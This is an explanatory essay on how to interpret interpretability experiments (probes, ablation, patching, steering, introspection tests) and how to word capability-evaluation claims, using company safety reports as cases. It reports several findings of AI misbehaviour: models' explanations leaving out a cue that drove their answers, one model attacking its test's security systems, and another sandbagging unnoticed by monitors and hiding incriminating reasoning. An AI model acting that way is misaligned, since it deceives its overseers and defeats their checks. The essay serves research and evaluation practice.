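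The evidence still supports the claim that these models notice something unusual, but it does not establish that they notice a change to their activations as such. The difference matters to anyone who hopes that a model could report tampering with its internals, because a strange prompt might trigger the same report. The question is open for Claude because only Anthropic can alter the activations of the model that Lindsey tested.

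Models that process images can make a related mistake by describing an injected concept as part of an image. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) added the pattern for an object to a model's activations while the model processed photographs that did not contain that object. The model mentioned the object in 87% of its captions.

Singh and colleagues argue that success in the two-way test is not evidence of introspection, though they do not conclude that the models lack it. They add that even success in their own three-way test would not be enough, since a model could pass by following a simple rule that reports tampering whenever the activations grow too large, without monitoring anything. They want evidence that the model represents facts about its own states, and they cite *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* as a first step. That study traces detection to features that respond to many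 kinds of disturbance and switch off other features that would otherwise produce "no".

Part of the disagreement is about the word "introspection". Lindsey requires the model to have an internal representation of its own state, but this representation may capture only that a thought was unusual in its context. He says he has not directly demonstrated such a representation. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also argues that detecting an anomaly can be the first stage of introspection. Singh and colleagues accept that Lindsey defines his target by what the model can do, but object to the stronger interpretation that the term suggests.

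#### Detecting a concept without knowing which

The original experiment counted a trial as a success only if the model named the injected concept, which suggests that the model can identify what was injected. Lederman and Mahowald think that detection and naming are separate. In their experiment, Qwen's detection rate peaked at 54% of coherent answers, but it named the right concept in at most 14%. The 14% may be too high, because they told the grader to be lenient and found that it was sometimes too lenient. When Qwen named a wrong concept, that concept was "apple" 75% of the time, whatever the injected word was.

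A simpler explanation for the correct names is that injecting a concept makes the model more likely to say the word for it. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, detection hardly changed, but with injection in the later layers, Qwen mentioned the concept much less often. Correct names also came later in the answer than wrong ones. With injection at layer 35, they came after about 43 words, compared with 12 for wrong guesses.

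*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also finds that detection and naming rely on largely distinct mechanisms, so Lindsey's later work and his critics mostly agree on this point. The evidence still supports the claim that the model detects an injection but, at least for the open-weight models, not the claim that it knows what was injected. A correct name is weak evidence of introspection unless the experimenters have ruled out the simpler explanation. Lederman and Mahowald still tentatively conclude that these models can introspect, because they count noticing that something is wrong as introspection.

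#### Outside the original prompt

Lindsey injected new sets of concepts into Opus 4.1 and found successes in every category, most often with abstract nouns such as "justice", so the effect extends beyond the first 50 words. It depends much more on the prompt than on the choice of concept. When he asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the set-up, the model said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% with one, and only 2 of the 50 answers with an injection suggested that it was aware of the concept.

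A general claim about language models has even less support. Ferrara's null result on the same question counts against assuming that the ability is widespread, though it doesn't contradict the result for Claude because it came from smaller open-weight models. Weak elicitation may be hiding some of the ability. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, training one small addition to Gemma's activations raised its detection rate by 75 percentage points on concepts not used in training, without increasing false alarms. The evidence still fits Lindsey's description of the ability as "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

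## What probes, ablations and patching support

A model's answers could not show whether it had detected a change to its activations or only noticed something odd. To answer such questions, researchers look inside the network, mostly with four methods. They train a probe on activations, remove a component (ablation), copy activations from one run to another (patching), or add a direction to the activations (steering). All four can produce strong results even when the model doesn't use the information being studied.

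Suppose a model continues "The keys on the table" with "are" and "The key on the table" with "is". It must be using the subject's grammatical number somewhere, and a researcher wants to find out where.

### Probes

To train a probe, the researcher

1. runs the model on several thousand sentences, half of them with plural subjects, and records the activations at one layer after the last word
2. trains a small classifier to predict "plural" or "singular" from most of these activations
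3. tests the classifier on the rest.

If the probe is right 95% of the time on unseen sentences, the subject's number is decodable at that layer. That doesn't show that the model uses it, because a network carries a lot of information about its input that later layers may never use. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for human vision in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Researchers can decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object.

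The probe may also score well by memorising which words are plural, even if the network doesn't encode number. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks (2019) test for this by giving each word a random label that stays the same throughout. The network was not trained to encode those labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. A probe that scores 95% on number and 92% on the random labels reveals little about the network. Shuffling labels separately for every example, as Ferrara did, shows how well a probe could score by luck. It can't expose memorisation, because no probe can predict labels that change at random from one example to the next.

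When a probe fails, the information may still be at another layer or word, or in a form that the probe can't detect. In Eftekharizadeh's study of self-explanation, the first attempt to decode a hint from a model's activations relied on a single direction to capture it, and failed on held-out questions. The hint could name any of up to seven answer options, which don't lie along one line. A method that fitted a separate effect for each option then recovered the same hint almost perfectly.

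### Ablation

The component is often an attention head, a part of a layer that moves information between words. The researcher

1. measures how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is" on a set of plural sentences
2. replaces the head's output with zeros, with its average over many inputs, or with its output on an unrelated input
3. runs the sentences again and measures the change
4. repeats the procedure with random heads from the same layers.

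If removing this head does far more damage than removing a random one, the behaviour depends on it in this set-up. But the head may still have nothing to do with number in particular. *The Neuroscience Lens*, part of the Mechanistic Validity website, describes "bottleneck" components, which computations need to pass through but which don't carry out those computations. To check for this, the researcher can test unrelated abilities, such as recalling capital cities, after removing the head. If those suffer as much, the head isn't specific to grammar.

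An ablation can also exaggerate a component's importance by disrupting later components. Hu and colleagues cite experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region immediately impaired singing because it disrupted circuits downstream. Birds with permanent damage to that region recovered their song. Replacing an attention head's output with zeros may likewise give later layers an input unlike any they received in training.

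The conclusion of an ablation test can change with what replaces the ablated outputs. The standard example is a circuit in GPT-2 Small that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". To test whether the circuit alone is enough, researchers ablate everything else and see how much of the behaviour survives. According to Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts*, the circuit does well when they replace the other components' outputs with averages, but its score falls below 0.50 when they use the outputs those components produce on other inputs.

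Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, identify a more general problem with this test. Ablating everything outside a circuit changes the conditions in which the circuit operates, so its score partly reflects how well it works under the changed conditions. They made controlled edits to circuits that people had identified, producing alternatives of equal size, and found that the circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour less well can score higher. This also limits what a random control can show. *MechRL* (2026), which trains agents to find circuits, replaces each discovered circuit with a random one of the same size and checks that the random one fails. This shows that the choice of connections matters, but a nearly correct circuit would pass the same check.

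An ablation with no measurable effect is weak evidence that a component plays no part, because the rest of the network may compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024), cited by Hu and colleagues, found that later components partly make up for an ablated attention head, by an amount that varies with the input. Hu and colleagues also describe an experiment on mice preparing a movement. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant area in one hemisphere, its activity soon returned to the right pattern, but when they silenced both hemispheres, it did not recover before the movement was due. Silencing only one side could have led them to conclude that the plan didn't depend on this area. The equivalent precaution in a network is to ablate a component together with its suspected backups. Without that test, the null supports only the claim that removing that component alone made no measurable difference.

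### Patching

Patching compares two runs that differ in one respect. The researcher

1. runs the model on "The keys on the table" and saves its activations
2. starts a second run on "The key on the table"
3. overwrites the activation at one layer and one word with the saved one
4. lets the run finish and measures how far the answer has moved from "is" towards "are".

If the answer moves most of the way, the copied activation is enough to change it under these conditions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) stress in *Position*, a paper on causal claims about models' internals, that this doesn't show that the patched location is necessary, since a patch elsewhere might work equally well. The result supports "number affects the answer through this location" only if the researcher has also ruled out a generic disturbance. The control is to patch in an activation from another singular sentence,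 such as "The cup on the table". If that moves the answer towards "are" by the same amount, the effect isn't due to number.

Even a well-controlled patch may change the output through a pathway that is normally dormant. Makelov and colleagues (2024), cited by Eftekharizadeh, showed that patching part of an activation can have this effect. A researcher who finds such a patch has found a way to control the model, but may wrongly describe it as the way the model normally works.

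When a patch has no effect, the information may have reached the answer by another route. In the example, later layers can still read the word "key" directly. One positive control is to copy the activations of every word at that layer, which should change the answer fully to "are". If it doesn't, the patching code has a fault.

### Steering

For steering, the researcher subtracts the model's average activation on singular sentences from its average on plural ones, then adds multiples of the difference while the model reads a singular sentence. If "are" becomes more likely as the multiple grows, adding this direction influences the model's choice of verb. Joshi and colleagues point out that such a direction may mix several concepts, or work through a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use, so the evidence doesn't justify calling it "the model's representation of number".

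Steering experiments need, at minimum, a control that applies a push of equal size along a random direction. Unrelated questions can reveal a general bias, like the one that made Llama 3.1 8B answer "yes" to everything. If steering fails, the strength or the layer may have been wrong. Joshi and colleagues also note cases in which a probe decodes a concept accurately but steering along the same direction doesn't reliably change behaviour. In such cases, the probe's result still shows that the concept is decodable.

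### From "present" to "causally used"

Eftekharizadeh puts these distinctions in order. Information can be present, attributed, perturbable or causally used, and none of these properties implies the next. Each needs its own control, because each can appear to hold for a different accidental reason.

| Property | Typical result | What else could produce it | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | A probe recovers the information | The probe memorised the labels | A control task with random labels |
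| Attributed | A few components carry most of the effect | Those components matter for any fluent text | Random components from the same layers and of the same kind |
| Perturbable | Patching moves the output | Any foreign activation would move it | A patch that carries a different value of the variable |
| Causally used | Changing the variable's value inside the network moves the output to match | The fitting procedure found a direction that would move the output anyway | A direction fitted to scrambled labels, with edits of the same size |

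The control in the last row is the least familiar, and Eftekharizadeh's experiment shows why it matters.

### Does an explanation draw on the real cause?

A model's explanation of an answer it has already given may draw on whatever produced the answer, or it may be plausible but made up. Usually nobody knows what produced the answer, so Eftekharizadeh introduced a known cause by adding to each multiple-choice question the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always wrong.

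Over 2,116 questions, the cue raised the rate of choosing the named option by 68.3 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 65.0 in Qwen3-8B and 63.8 in Llama-3.2-3B, from a baseline of about 22%. In a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, the rate rose by 29.7 points. But when the models were asked why they had chosen the answer, their explanations credited the expert in 6.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and at most 1.8% for each of the other three. Scoring errors do not explain these low rates, because a search through all 8,464 explanations found only eight mentions that the automatic detector had missed, seven of them because the text had reached its length limit.

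There are two possible reasons the explanation doesn't mention the cue. The computation that produces the explanation may not use the cue, or it may use the cue without mentioning it. Eftekharizadeh tried to tell these apart with three tests of the network. Each test kept the answer under discussion fixed at X, so that an intervention could change only the explanation.

#### Components and copied activations

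An attribution test measured whether a small set of components carried the cue's effect on the explanation. The method had already worked in a positive control, which tested a more explicit cue's effect on the answer. In that control, across 35 questions, 24 of 476 components recovered 91% of the effect, 2.85 times as much as random components of the same layer and kind. On the explanation, the ratio was 2.42 for one set of questions but 1.85 for another, below the required 2. The effect was also too small relative to its spread. The test therefore couldn't show whether a few components carry this effect.

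A patching test copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation, which moved the model's next-word prediction by 0.194. Activations from a run with a different cue moved it by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect came from inserting activations from another run, whatever its cue. A patch from a run whose cue named a nonexistent option had ten times the effect of the original patch. Without these comparisons, the 0.194 would have looked like evidence that the explanation uses the cue.

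#### The scrambled direction

For the main test, Eftekharizadeh fitted directions that represent which option the cue named. On held-out questions, these directions predicted how changing the cue would change the activations, with an *R*² of 0.94 to 0.97 in the three main models (1 would be perfect). Eftekharizadeh then either erased the cue's direction from the activations or replaced its value with the value under a different cue. The table gives each intervention's effect on the explanation's first word as a percentage of the effect of changing the cue in the prompt, with 95% intervals.

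| Model | Erasing the direction | Replacing its value |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.00% (−0.29 to 0.30) | −0.02% (−0.07 to 0.03) |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.001% (−0.015 to 0.013) | 0.012% (0.001 to 0.022) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28% (0.22 to 0.35) | 0.00% (−0.03 to 0.03) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.06% (−0.13 to 0.01) | 0.047% (0.020 to 0.075) |

The largest effect was in Llama-3.2-3B, where the direction had an *R*² of 0.95. Erasing it changed the explanation clearly more than erasing a random direction with matched geometry in all three repetitions. But a direction fitted the same way to labels scrambled so that they no longer indicated which option the cue had named reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The result therefore failed the preset rule, which required the upper confidence limit on that share to be below 50%.

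Differences in edit size do not explain this failure. Erasing a direction removes the part of the activation that lies along it, so erasing two directions of equal length can produce edits of very different sizes. Here, the typical scrambled edit was 0.83 to 1.04 times the size of the real one. The control is still imperfect because scrambling also changed which pairs of options the procedure compared.

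The result supports "not established", and there are further reasons not to read it as evidence of absence. Eftekharizadeh edited one layer at one word, but the cue remained in the prompt, so the model could still use it directly when generating the explanation. The edited layer was also the one where the cue was easiest to decode, which was layer 2 or 3 in the models for which the paper's main text gives it. Information from the prompt is often easiest to decode early in the network, whether or not later layers use it from that point.

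The two Llama models illustrate that decodability is weak evidence of use. The cue changed the smaller model's answers less than half as often as the larger one's, yet it was almost equally decodable in both (*R*² of 0.941 and 0.955).

#### The model that passed

Only Llama-3.2-1B met the criterion, and only when Eftekharizadeh replaced the direction's value. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because an effect this far from zero would have a p-value below 0.01 even after a Bonferroni correction for the eight combinations of model and edit.

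The unequal sizes of the edits are a more serious problem. The real edit was roughly three times as large as the scrambled one and twelve times as large as the random one. If the effect grows in proportion to the edit, a scrambled direction just as potent as the real one would have produced only about 37% of the real one's effect. That is below the 50% threshold, so the model could have passed even if the cue's identity made no difference. Eftekharizadeh leaves a test with equal-sized edits for a later study.

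Even with equal edits, changing the cue from X to another option would still have changed both the option the expert named and whether the expert agreed with the answer the model was explaining. A clean pass would show that the explanation responds to the combined change, and a further experiment would be needed to separate the two effects.

### When an exact zero is a limit of resolution

Eftekharizadeh also checked whether the edits changed the models' written explanations. In one of the three repetitions, the measured effect was exactly zero in 1,126 of 1,164 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 2,975 of 2,988 for Qwen3-8B and 1,987 of 2,010 for Llama-3.2-3B. These numbers look like strong evidence that the edits did nothing.

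The zeros come from greedy decoding, in which a model always writes the most probable next word. Suppose "the" has a probability of 40% and "a" has 30%. An edit that changes these to 37% and 33% has had a real effect, but the model still writes "the". If the edit doesn't change the most probable word at any step, the two explanations are identical and the measured effect is exactly zero.

Many such zeros produce a confidence interval from 0 to 0, which would pass an equivalence test with any margin. The interval is that narrow because the measurement can't detect small changes. Showing that the effect is negligible requires a finer measurement, such as the word probabilities in the table above, and the conclusion then applies only to those probabilities. Researchers can also report that the text did not change at the strength tested.

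Coarse measurements can also give misleading positive results. If an edit tips one close choice between words, the rest of the explanation may change completely, and a single such case can make the average effect look large. When one control edit changed the text in this experiment, the other control changed it in the same way, so those changes were not specific to any direction. Raising the edit strength until the text changes would not solve the problem, because the researcher would be searching for a setting that gives a positive result.

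### Pearl's ladder and the wording of claims

Joshi and colleagues relate the wording of a claim to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions. Their example is a model that refuses some requests.

| Rung | Question | What an answer supports | Typical methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations go together with refusal? | Refusal is decodable here | Probes |
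| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | Ablation, patching, steering |
| Counterfactual | Would this prompt have met with a refusal if the activations had been different? | This change would have caused a refusal in this case | Patching a single case, tests that rule out alternatives |

Evidence for a claim at one level doesn't support a claim at a higher level. For example, a probe can't show that a layer causes refusals, and a successful ablation can't show that the researcher has found the only refusal mechanism.

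The counterfactual rung is easier to reach in a network than the paper sometimes suggests. A researcher can rerun a model on the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder. To say what the model would have done "if it had considered the request harmless", the researcher must know which activations represent that judgement and which to leave unchanged.

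Even when a claim is at the right level, several circuits can produce the same behaviour, and a search may return only one of them. The search then supports the claim that this is a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, but calling it "the circuit for this behaviour" requires evidence against the alternatives.

#### How often the wording outruns the method

In a pilot audit of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the rung of each claim's wording with the rung of the method behind it. Of 185 claims, 53.5% used wording that could suggest a higher rung than the method had reached (95% interval 44% to 63%), and 12.4% were two rungs too high. This mismatch was about as common in the body of the papers as in the abstracts, so lack of space doesn't explain it. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, at 64%.

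These percentages depend heavily on the labeller. Claude Opus 4.5 made the main set of labels with some human oversight. When seven language models repeated the task from fixed instructions, their rates ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%, and Opus 4.5 gave 41.9%. Agreement on which rung a claim's wording belonged to was below the standard Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. The audit also coded hedged claims as unhedged.

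The ratings depend heavily on how a few common verbs are read. The labelling instructions put "encodes" on the highest rung, so "the model encodes number" is two rungs too high for a probing paper. But the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to other researchers puts "X encodes Y" on the lowest rung, where the same sentence would be acceptable. They acknowledge that many researchers use "encodes" to mean only "is decodable from". Treating 12 claims with such conventional wording as acceptable lowers the overall rate to 47.0%.

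The audit supports the claim that readers can often take more from the wording than the method established, but it doesn't reliably measure how often this happens. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show the findings are wrong. A writer can avoid the ambiguity by using "is decodable from" for a probe and "changing X changed Y" for an intervention.

In their *Position* paper on disclosing the assumptions behind causal claims, Lin and Liu (2026) checked whether papers on models' internals have a section stating the assumptions under which their evidence would identify a cause. None of the 10 papers in a hand-picked sample had one, and two human coders found none in a set of 30. If those 30 were a random sample, the upper limit on the share of papers with such a section would be 9.5%. Checking for a section takes less judgement than ranking verbs, so this finding is more reliable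 than the audit's percentages, but it is also narrower, since a paper can state its assumptions elsewhere.

### Five tiers for claims about circuits

Mechanistic Validity proposes five tiers for combining the results of several tests on the same circuit. Its home page names no authors, so readers can judge the scheme only by its reasoning.

| Tier | Main requirements | Example on the site |
|---|---|---|
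| Proposed | A precise, testable claim and at least one measurement | A probe result without an intervention |
| Causally suggestive | Ablation does more damage than removing random components of equal size, and the effect is not tiny | The GPT-2 circuit for sentences about Mary and John, as first tested |
| Mechanistically supported | The circuit is enough by itself, and ablating it largely spares other behaviours | A GPT-2 circuit that compares years |
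| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the result holds for new prompts or model sizes | Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences (the strongest candidate) |
| Validated (within scope) | Every part has a known function, and a new numerical prediction has come true | A tiny network trained on modular addition |

To reach a tier, a claim must meet all of that tier's requirements, so its weakest kind of evidence sets the limit. Excellent ablation results can't lift a claim above "proposed" if the measurement is unreliable. This rule is sensible for mechanistic claims, because more ablations would not make up for a missing control.

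Two further verdicts are outside the sequence. A claim is "underdetermined" if the evidence fits rival accounts about equally well (a likelihood ratio close to 1). It is "disconfirmed" if a specific prediction has failed or the result has proved to be an artefact. If a claim predicts that ablating an attention head will impair performance and it doesn't, other parts of the network may have compensated, so the safer verdict is "not established" until someone has tested for compensation.

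The scheme also uses "necessary" and "specificity" differently from the other authors. Mechanistic Validity calls a component "necessary" if ablating it does more damage than a random ablation. Joshi and colleagues put "necessary" on the counterfactual rung, because the network might have produced the behaviour some other way without the component. The meaning of "specificity" varies even more. In Mechanistic Validity, it means that an ablation harms one behaviour much more than others. In *MechRL*, it means that a random circuit of the same size would not work as a substitute. Eftekharizadeh uses it to mean that the effect depends on the variable named in the claim. A study can pass one of these tests and fail another, so a report should name the comparison instead of calling the effect "specific".

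Under these tiers, Eftekharizadeh's result on Llama-3.2-3B would be rated "proposed", because an effect of 0.28% is tiny. If the effect had been large, the result would have qualified as "causally suggestive" based on the random-direction control, even though a direction with scrambled labels reproduced most of the effect. Claims about a particular variable therefore need a scrambled-label control in addition to the tier's requirements.

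A tier alone doesn't show what evidence is missing, so Mechanistic Validity also calls for the strongest and weakest evidence, the main gap and the scope of the claim. The site's *Case Study* of the Mary-and-John circuit, for example, passes the circuit on necessity but notes that the result depends on the ablation method. It also lists untested predictions, including one about whether other sizes of GPT-2 use the same structure.

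*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes grades from A to E and a tool that uses a language model to check whether a written explanation of a circuit gives evidence for each item on a checklist. The tool can find a missing control quickly, but it would be less effective at detecting a control that is present but badly matched, like the one in Llama-3.2-1B. Eftekharizadeh found that fault only by measuring the edits themselves.

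## Writing the claim, and judging one that others have written

Many readers see only a sentence or two about an evaluation, so those sentences have to state its conditions. The table gives an example sentence for each claim level. The first four concern a model that never broke into the practice server, and the last three concern a model that a laboratory has fine-tuned on hacking exercises.

| Level | Model sentence | Wording that overstates it |
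|---|---|---|
| Instrument failure | A model that can break into this server also scored 0 of 50, so the test gives no evidence about the tested model. | We found no evidence that the model can break in. |
| Non-detection | We did not establish that the model can break into this server, in a test that detected the ability in another model. | The model lacks the ability. |
| Bound | Under these conditions, the model breaks into this server on fewer than 5.8% of attempts (95% confidence). | The test rules out the ability. |
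| Inability | The model cannot usefully help an attacker break into servers like this one, provided that the assumptions listed below hold. | The model is safe. |
| Detected effect | After fine-tuning on hacking exercises, the model broke in on 20 of 50 attempts, up from 5 of 50. | The exercises taught it to break in. |
| Specific effect | A copy fine-tuned for equally long on ordinary code broke in on only 6 of 50 attempts, so the content of the exercises made the difference. | The model is now a capable hacker. |
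| General property | The fine-tuned model also broke into 14 of 20 servers of kinds that the exercises did not cover. | The model can break into any server. |

"Cannot" covers every prompt, every tool and any number of attempts, including those nobody tried. Fifty failures in 50 attempts are compatible with a success rate of 5%, and at that rate an attacker who made 50 attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. To justify "cannot", a writer needs an upper bound far below 5.8%, as well as the assumptions under which that bound applies to real attacks.

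"Safe" is a judgment rather than a test result, because whether a failure rate is acceptable depends on the harm, the number of users and the other safeguards. If the report gives the rate instead, a bank and a bookshop can each decide whether it is acceptable for their own use.

"No evidence of" a problem can be a true statement even if the test was broken, tiny or never run. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company has not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, an especially dangerous way around the model's safeguards. That finding would be impressive after a thousand hours of expert attacks but would mean little after an afternoon. The effort belongs in the same sentence as the finding, as in "Twelve testers spent 400 hours and found no critical jailbreak."

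A test can "rule out" a rate or an effect of a given size, so the writer should state the size, as in the model sentence for a bound.

### The fields a reader cannot do without

Kaur's reporting template has 22 fields for each category of harm. All are useful, but a reader can calculate several of them, such as the effective sample size and the likelihood ratio, from the others. Three more describe how well the result carries over to real use, other wordings and new kinds of attack, and they matter only if the report makes a claim about those. The evidence threshold belongs with the decision, which someone else may make. The template also needs a separate field for the model's configuration, which it lacks, because the same model can give a different result with different tools.

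That leaves eight fields. Here they are for the 50 attempts on the practice server, with a control that broke in on 45 of its 50 attempts and a grader that catches 60% of successes.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property | Gaining administrator access to the practice server |
| Configuration | Exact model version, command line and network scanner, two-hour limit, safeguards off |
| Elicitation | Four prompts tried on other servers and the best one kept; no fine-tuning |
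| Trial unit | One attempt on a freshly reset server, with nothing carried over |
| Counts | 0 recorded successes in 50 attempts, none excluded |
| Control results | A known-capable model with the same set-up broke in on 45 of 50 attempts, confirmed by hand; the grader recorded 27 of the 45 |
| Interval | Success rate below 12.5%, one-sided, at 90% confidence |
| Claim supported | A bound, for this server and this set-up |

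The control entry has to state who counted the successes. A grader that misses four successes in ten could not have recorded 45 of 50, so that count must come from someone who checked the server. The same check gives the grader's miss rate, since the grader recorded 27 of the 45 real break-ins.

The limit is 12.5% instead of 5.8% because the grader may catch as few as 47% of successes. The confidence level is 90% because the 12.5% figure combines two 95% limits. The calculation assumes that the grader recognises the tested model's break-ins as reliably as it recognises the control's.

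The report could then end like this:

> Our automatic grader recorded no break-ins in the model's 50 independent attempts at the practice server. A model known to have the ability broke in on 45 of 50 attempts with the same prompts, tools and time limit, so the task was feasible in this set-up. The grader recognised only 27 of those 45 break-ins. Allowing for the break-ins it misses, we conclude that the model breaks into this server on fewer than 12.5% of attempts under these conditions (90% confidence). We did not test other servers, better tools or longer attempts, and the result does not show that the model is unable to break into servers.

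A laboratory could improve this paragraph with little work by checking the server after each of the tested model's 50 attempts. If the checks found no break-in, the limit would no longer depend on the grader and would return to 5.8% at 95% confidence.

### Questions for someone else's claim

Company statements about dangerous capabilities seldom come with all eight fields. A reader can still get a long way by asking:

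1. What does the sentence claim, and at which level?
2. How does the company define the property, and where is the threshold?
3. What results does it show, with what counts, and for which version of the model?
4. Would the test have come out differently if the claim were false?
5. What else has to be true for those results to support the claim?

### OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them, without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal.

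Taken literally, "cannot rule out" gives almost no information about the model, since a company that had run no tests could truthfully write the same. On the scale used here, it means that a claim of inability has failed. The statement is informative mainly because OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower High level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites internal evaluations from the preceding days and expert assessments as evidence, but gives no scores or counts, so a reader can't tell whether Astra was borderline or almost certainly over the threshold. That omission is forgivable in a warning published the day after the company reached its conclusion.

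On 1 September, OpenAI went further and designated Astra as Critical. This is a claim of a general property, because the definition requires success on "many" systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives three kinds of evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws.
- Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.
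- In assessments led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

The second set was the right response to possible contamination, and the unknown flaws are even stronger evidence, since a model can't have memorised an exploit for a flaw that nobody had reported. Together the results establish that Astra can find and exploit new flaws in some well-defended software. They don't show that it can do so in "many" critical systems, because that claim assumes the skill carries over from a browser and an operating system to, say, the control software of a power grid.

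The amount of human help is also unclear. The threshold requires success "without human intervention", while OpenAI summarizes the finding with the phrase "without a person guiding each step", which would allow someone to guide a few steps. The post doesn't describe how much the experts contributed. The designation is still reasonable, partly because wrongly calling a model Critical does less damage than wrongly calling it harmless.

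#### A null in the same announcement

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack the surrounding security systems when given a very hard hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Sol serves as a positive control, because its attempts show that the test can elicit the behavior. OpenAI words the result carefully, stating that the figures describe tests without cyber safeguards, not normal use.

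The text doesn't give the number of tests. With 95% confidence, no attempts in 20 tests would put the rate below 14%, and none in 500 would put it below 0.6%. OpenAI also calls Astra its "most aligned model to date", but the post compares it only with Sol.

Two days later, at the release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers instructed Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI found this only under instruction and reports that Astra breaks security restrictions less often than Sol overall. Even so, a null such as "the monitors flagged nothing" is now weaker evidence about Astra than about Sol. The overview also reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour in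 a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks. A reader can't judge this comparison without the counts, as with the claim that Claude 2 was "2x better".

### Anthropic on Claude Opus 5.5

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. CB-1 means that a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 means that a well-resourced team developing new weapons of these kinds could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit.

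"Not CB-2" is a claim of inability, the highest level for a null. Anthropic's reasons, given in the card's summary, are that Opus 5.5 "differed only modestly" from Claude Mythos 5.1 in the tests and was no better in several of the respects that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. The claim therefore depends largely on the earlier finding about Mythos 5.1.

In its report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists those weaknesses as few original ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor technical calibration and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Experts found errors of a factor of ten or more, and doses and yields that were guesses. This is better evidence than a bare null, because someone who can't spot these mistakes can't use the model in place of a specialist. The experts also rated how much the model helped them on a published scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to a world-leading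 expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2, and no expert gave a 4.

However, the ratings come from only three chemistry experts. Two judged the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and one gave it 0. If none of three experts gives a 4, then at 95% confidence, up to 63% of such experts might still give one. With ten experts, the figure would be 26%. The absence of a 4 also means little unless reviewers would give one when it was deserved. Evaluators could check this by having a specialist answer some of the questions in the model's place, without telling the reviewers.

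One exercise, however, suggests that the model can substitute for some expertise. Five biologists, each working with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. The graders could not reliably distinguish the plans of the two plant-disease specialists' teams from those of the three generalists' teams, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agrees with the exercise's organisers that generalists with the model largely overcame the gap in expertise. The result doesn't contradict the CB-2 finding, because the task was defensive and the specialists were not necessarily world leaders.

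Three gaps remain between this evidence and "not CB-2" for Opus 5.5:

- The red-teamers mostly used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training. Anthropic notes that some of the weaknesses may be more pronounced in that version than in the released one, and it is these weaknesses that support the conclusion.
- A well-resourced team could run the model many times and have competent scientists check its work. The conclusion assumes that this wouldn't make up for the weaknesses.
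- "Differed only modestly" is a claim of equivalence without a margin.

The third gap grows each time a model is cleared by comparison with an earlier one. Anthropic cleared Mythos 5.1 after "modest capability gains" over Mythos 5 and Opus 5, then cleared Opus 5.5 partly by comparison with Mythos 5.1. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator thezvi describes the same reasoning for Opus 5 in July and finds it sensible. It is sensible for any single model, but a series of modest gains could take a model across the threshold without any one step looking like a crossing. The list of disqualifying weaknesses protects against this because it sets a standard that doesn't move with each release. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 failed to improve on "several" of these weaknesses, but doesn't specify in the summary whether it overcame the rest.

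The threshold can also change between reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes since the previous report. Anyone comparing verdicts on older and newer models should check that both use the same threshold.

The results on Mythos 5.1 support a sentence such as "In expert testing, we did not find that the model can replace a world-leading specialist, and we observed weaknesses that would make this difficult." That sentence applies to Opus 5.5 to the extent that the two models are alike. Anthropic didn't rely on the claim alone, because it released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it had applied to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

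### Do company reports support their conclusions?

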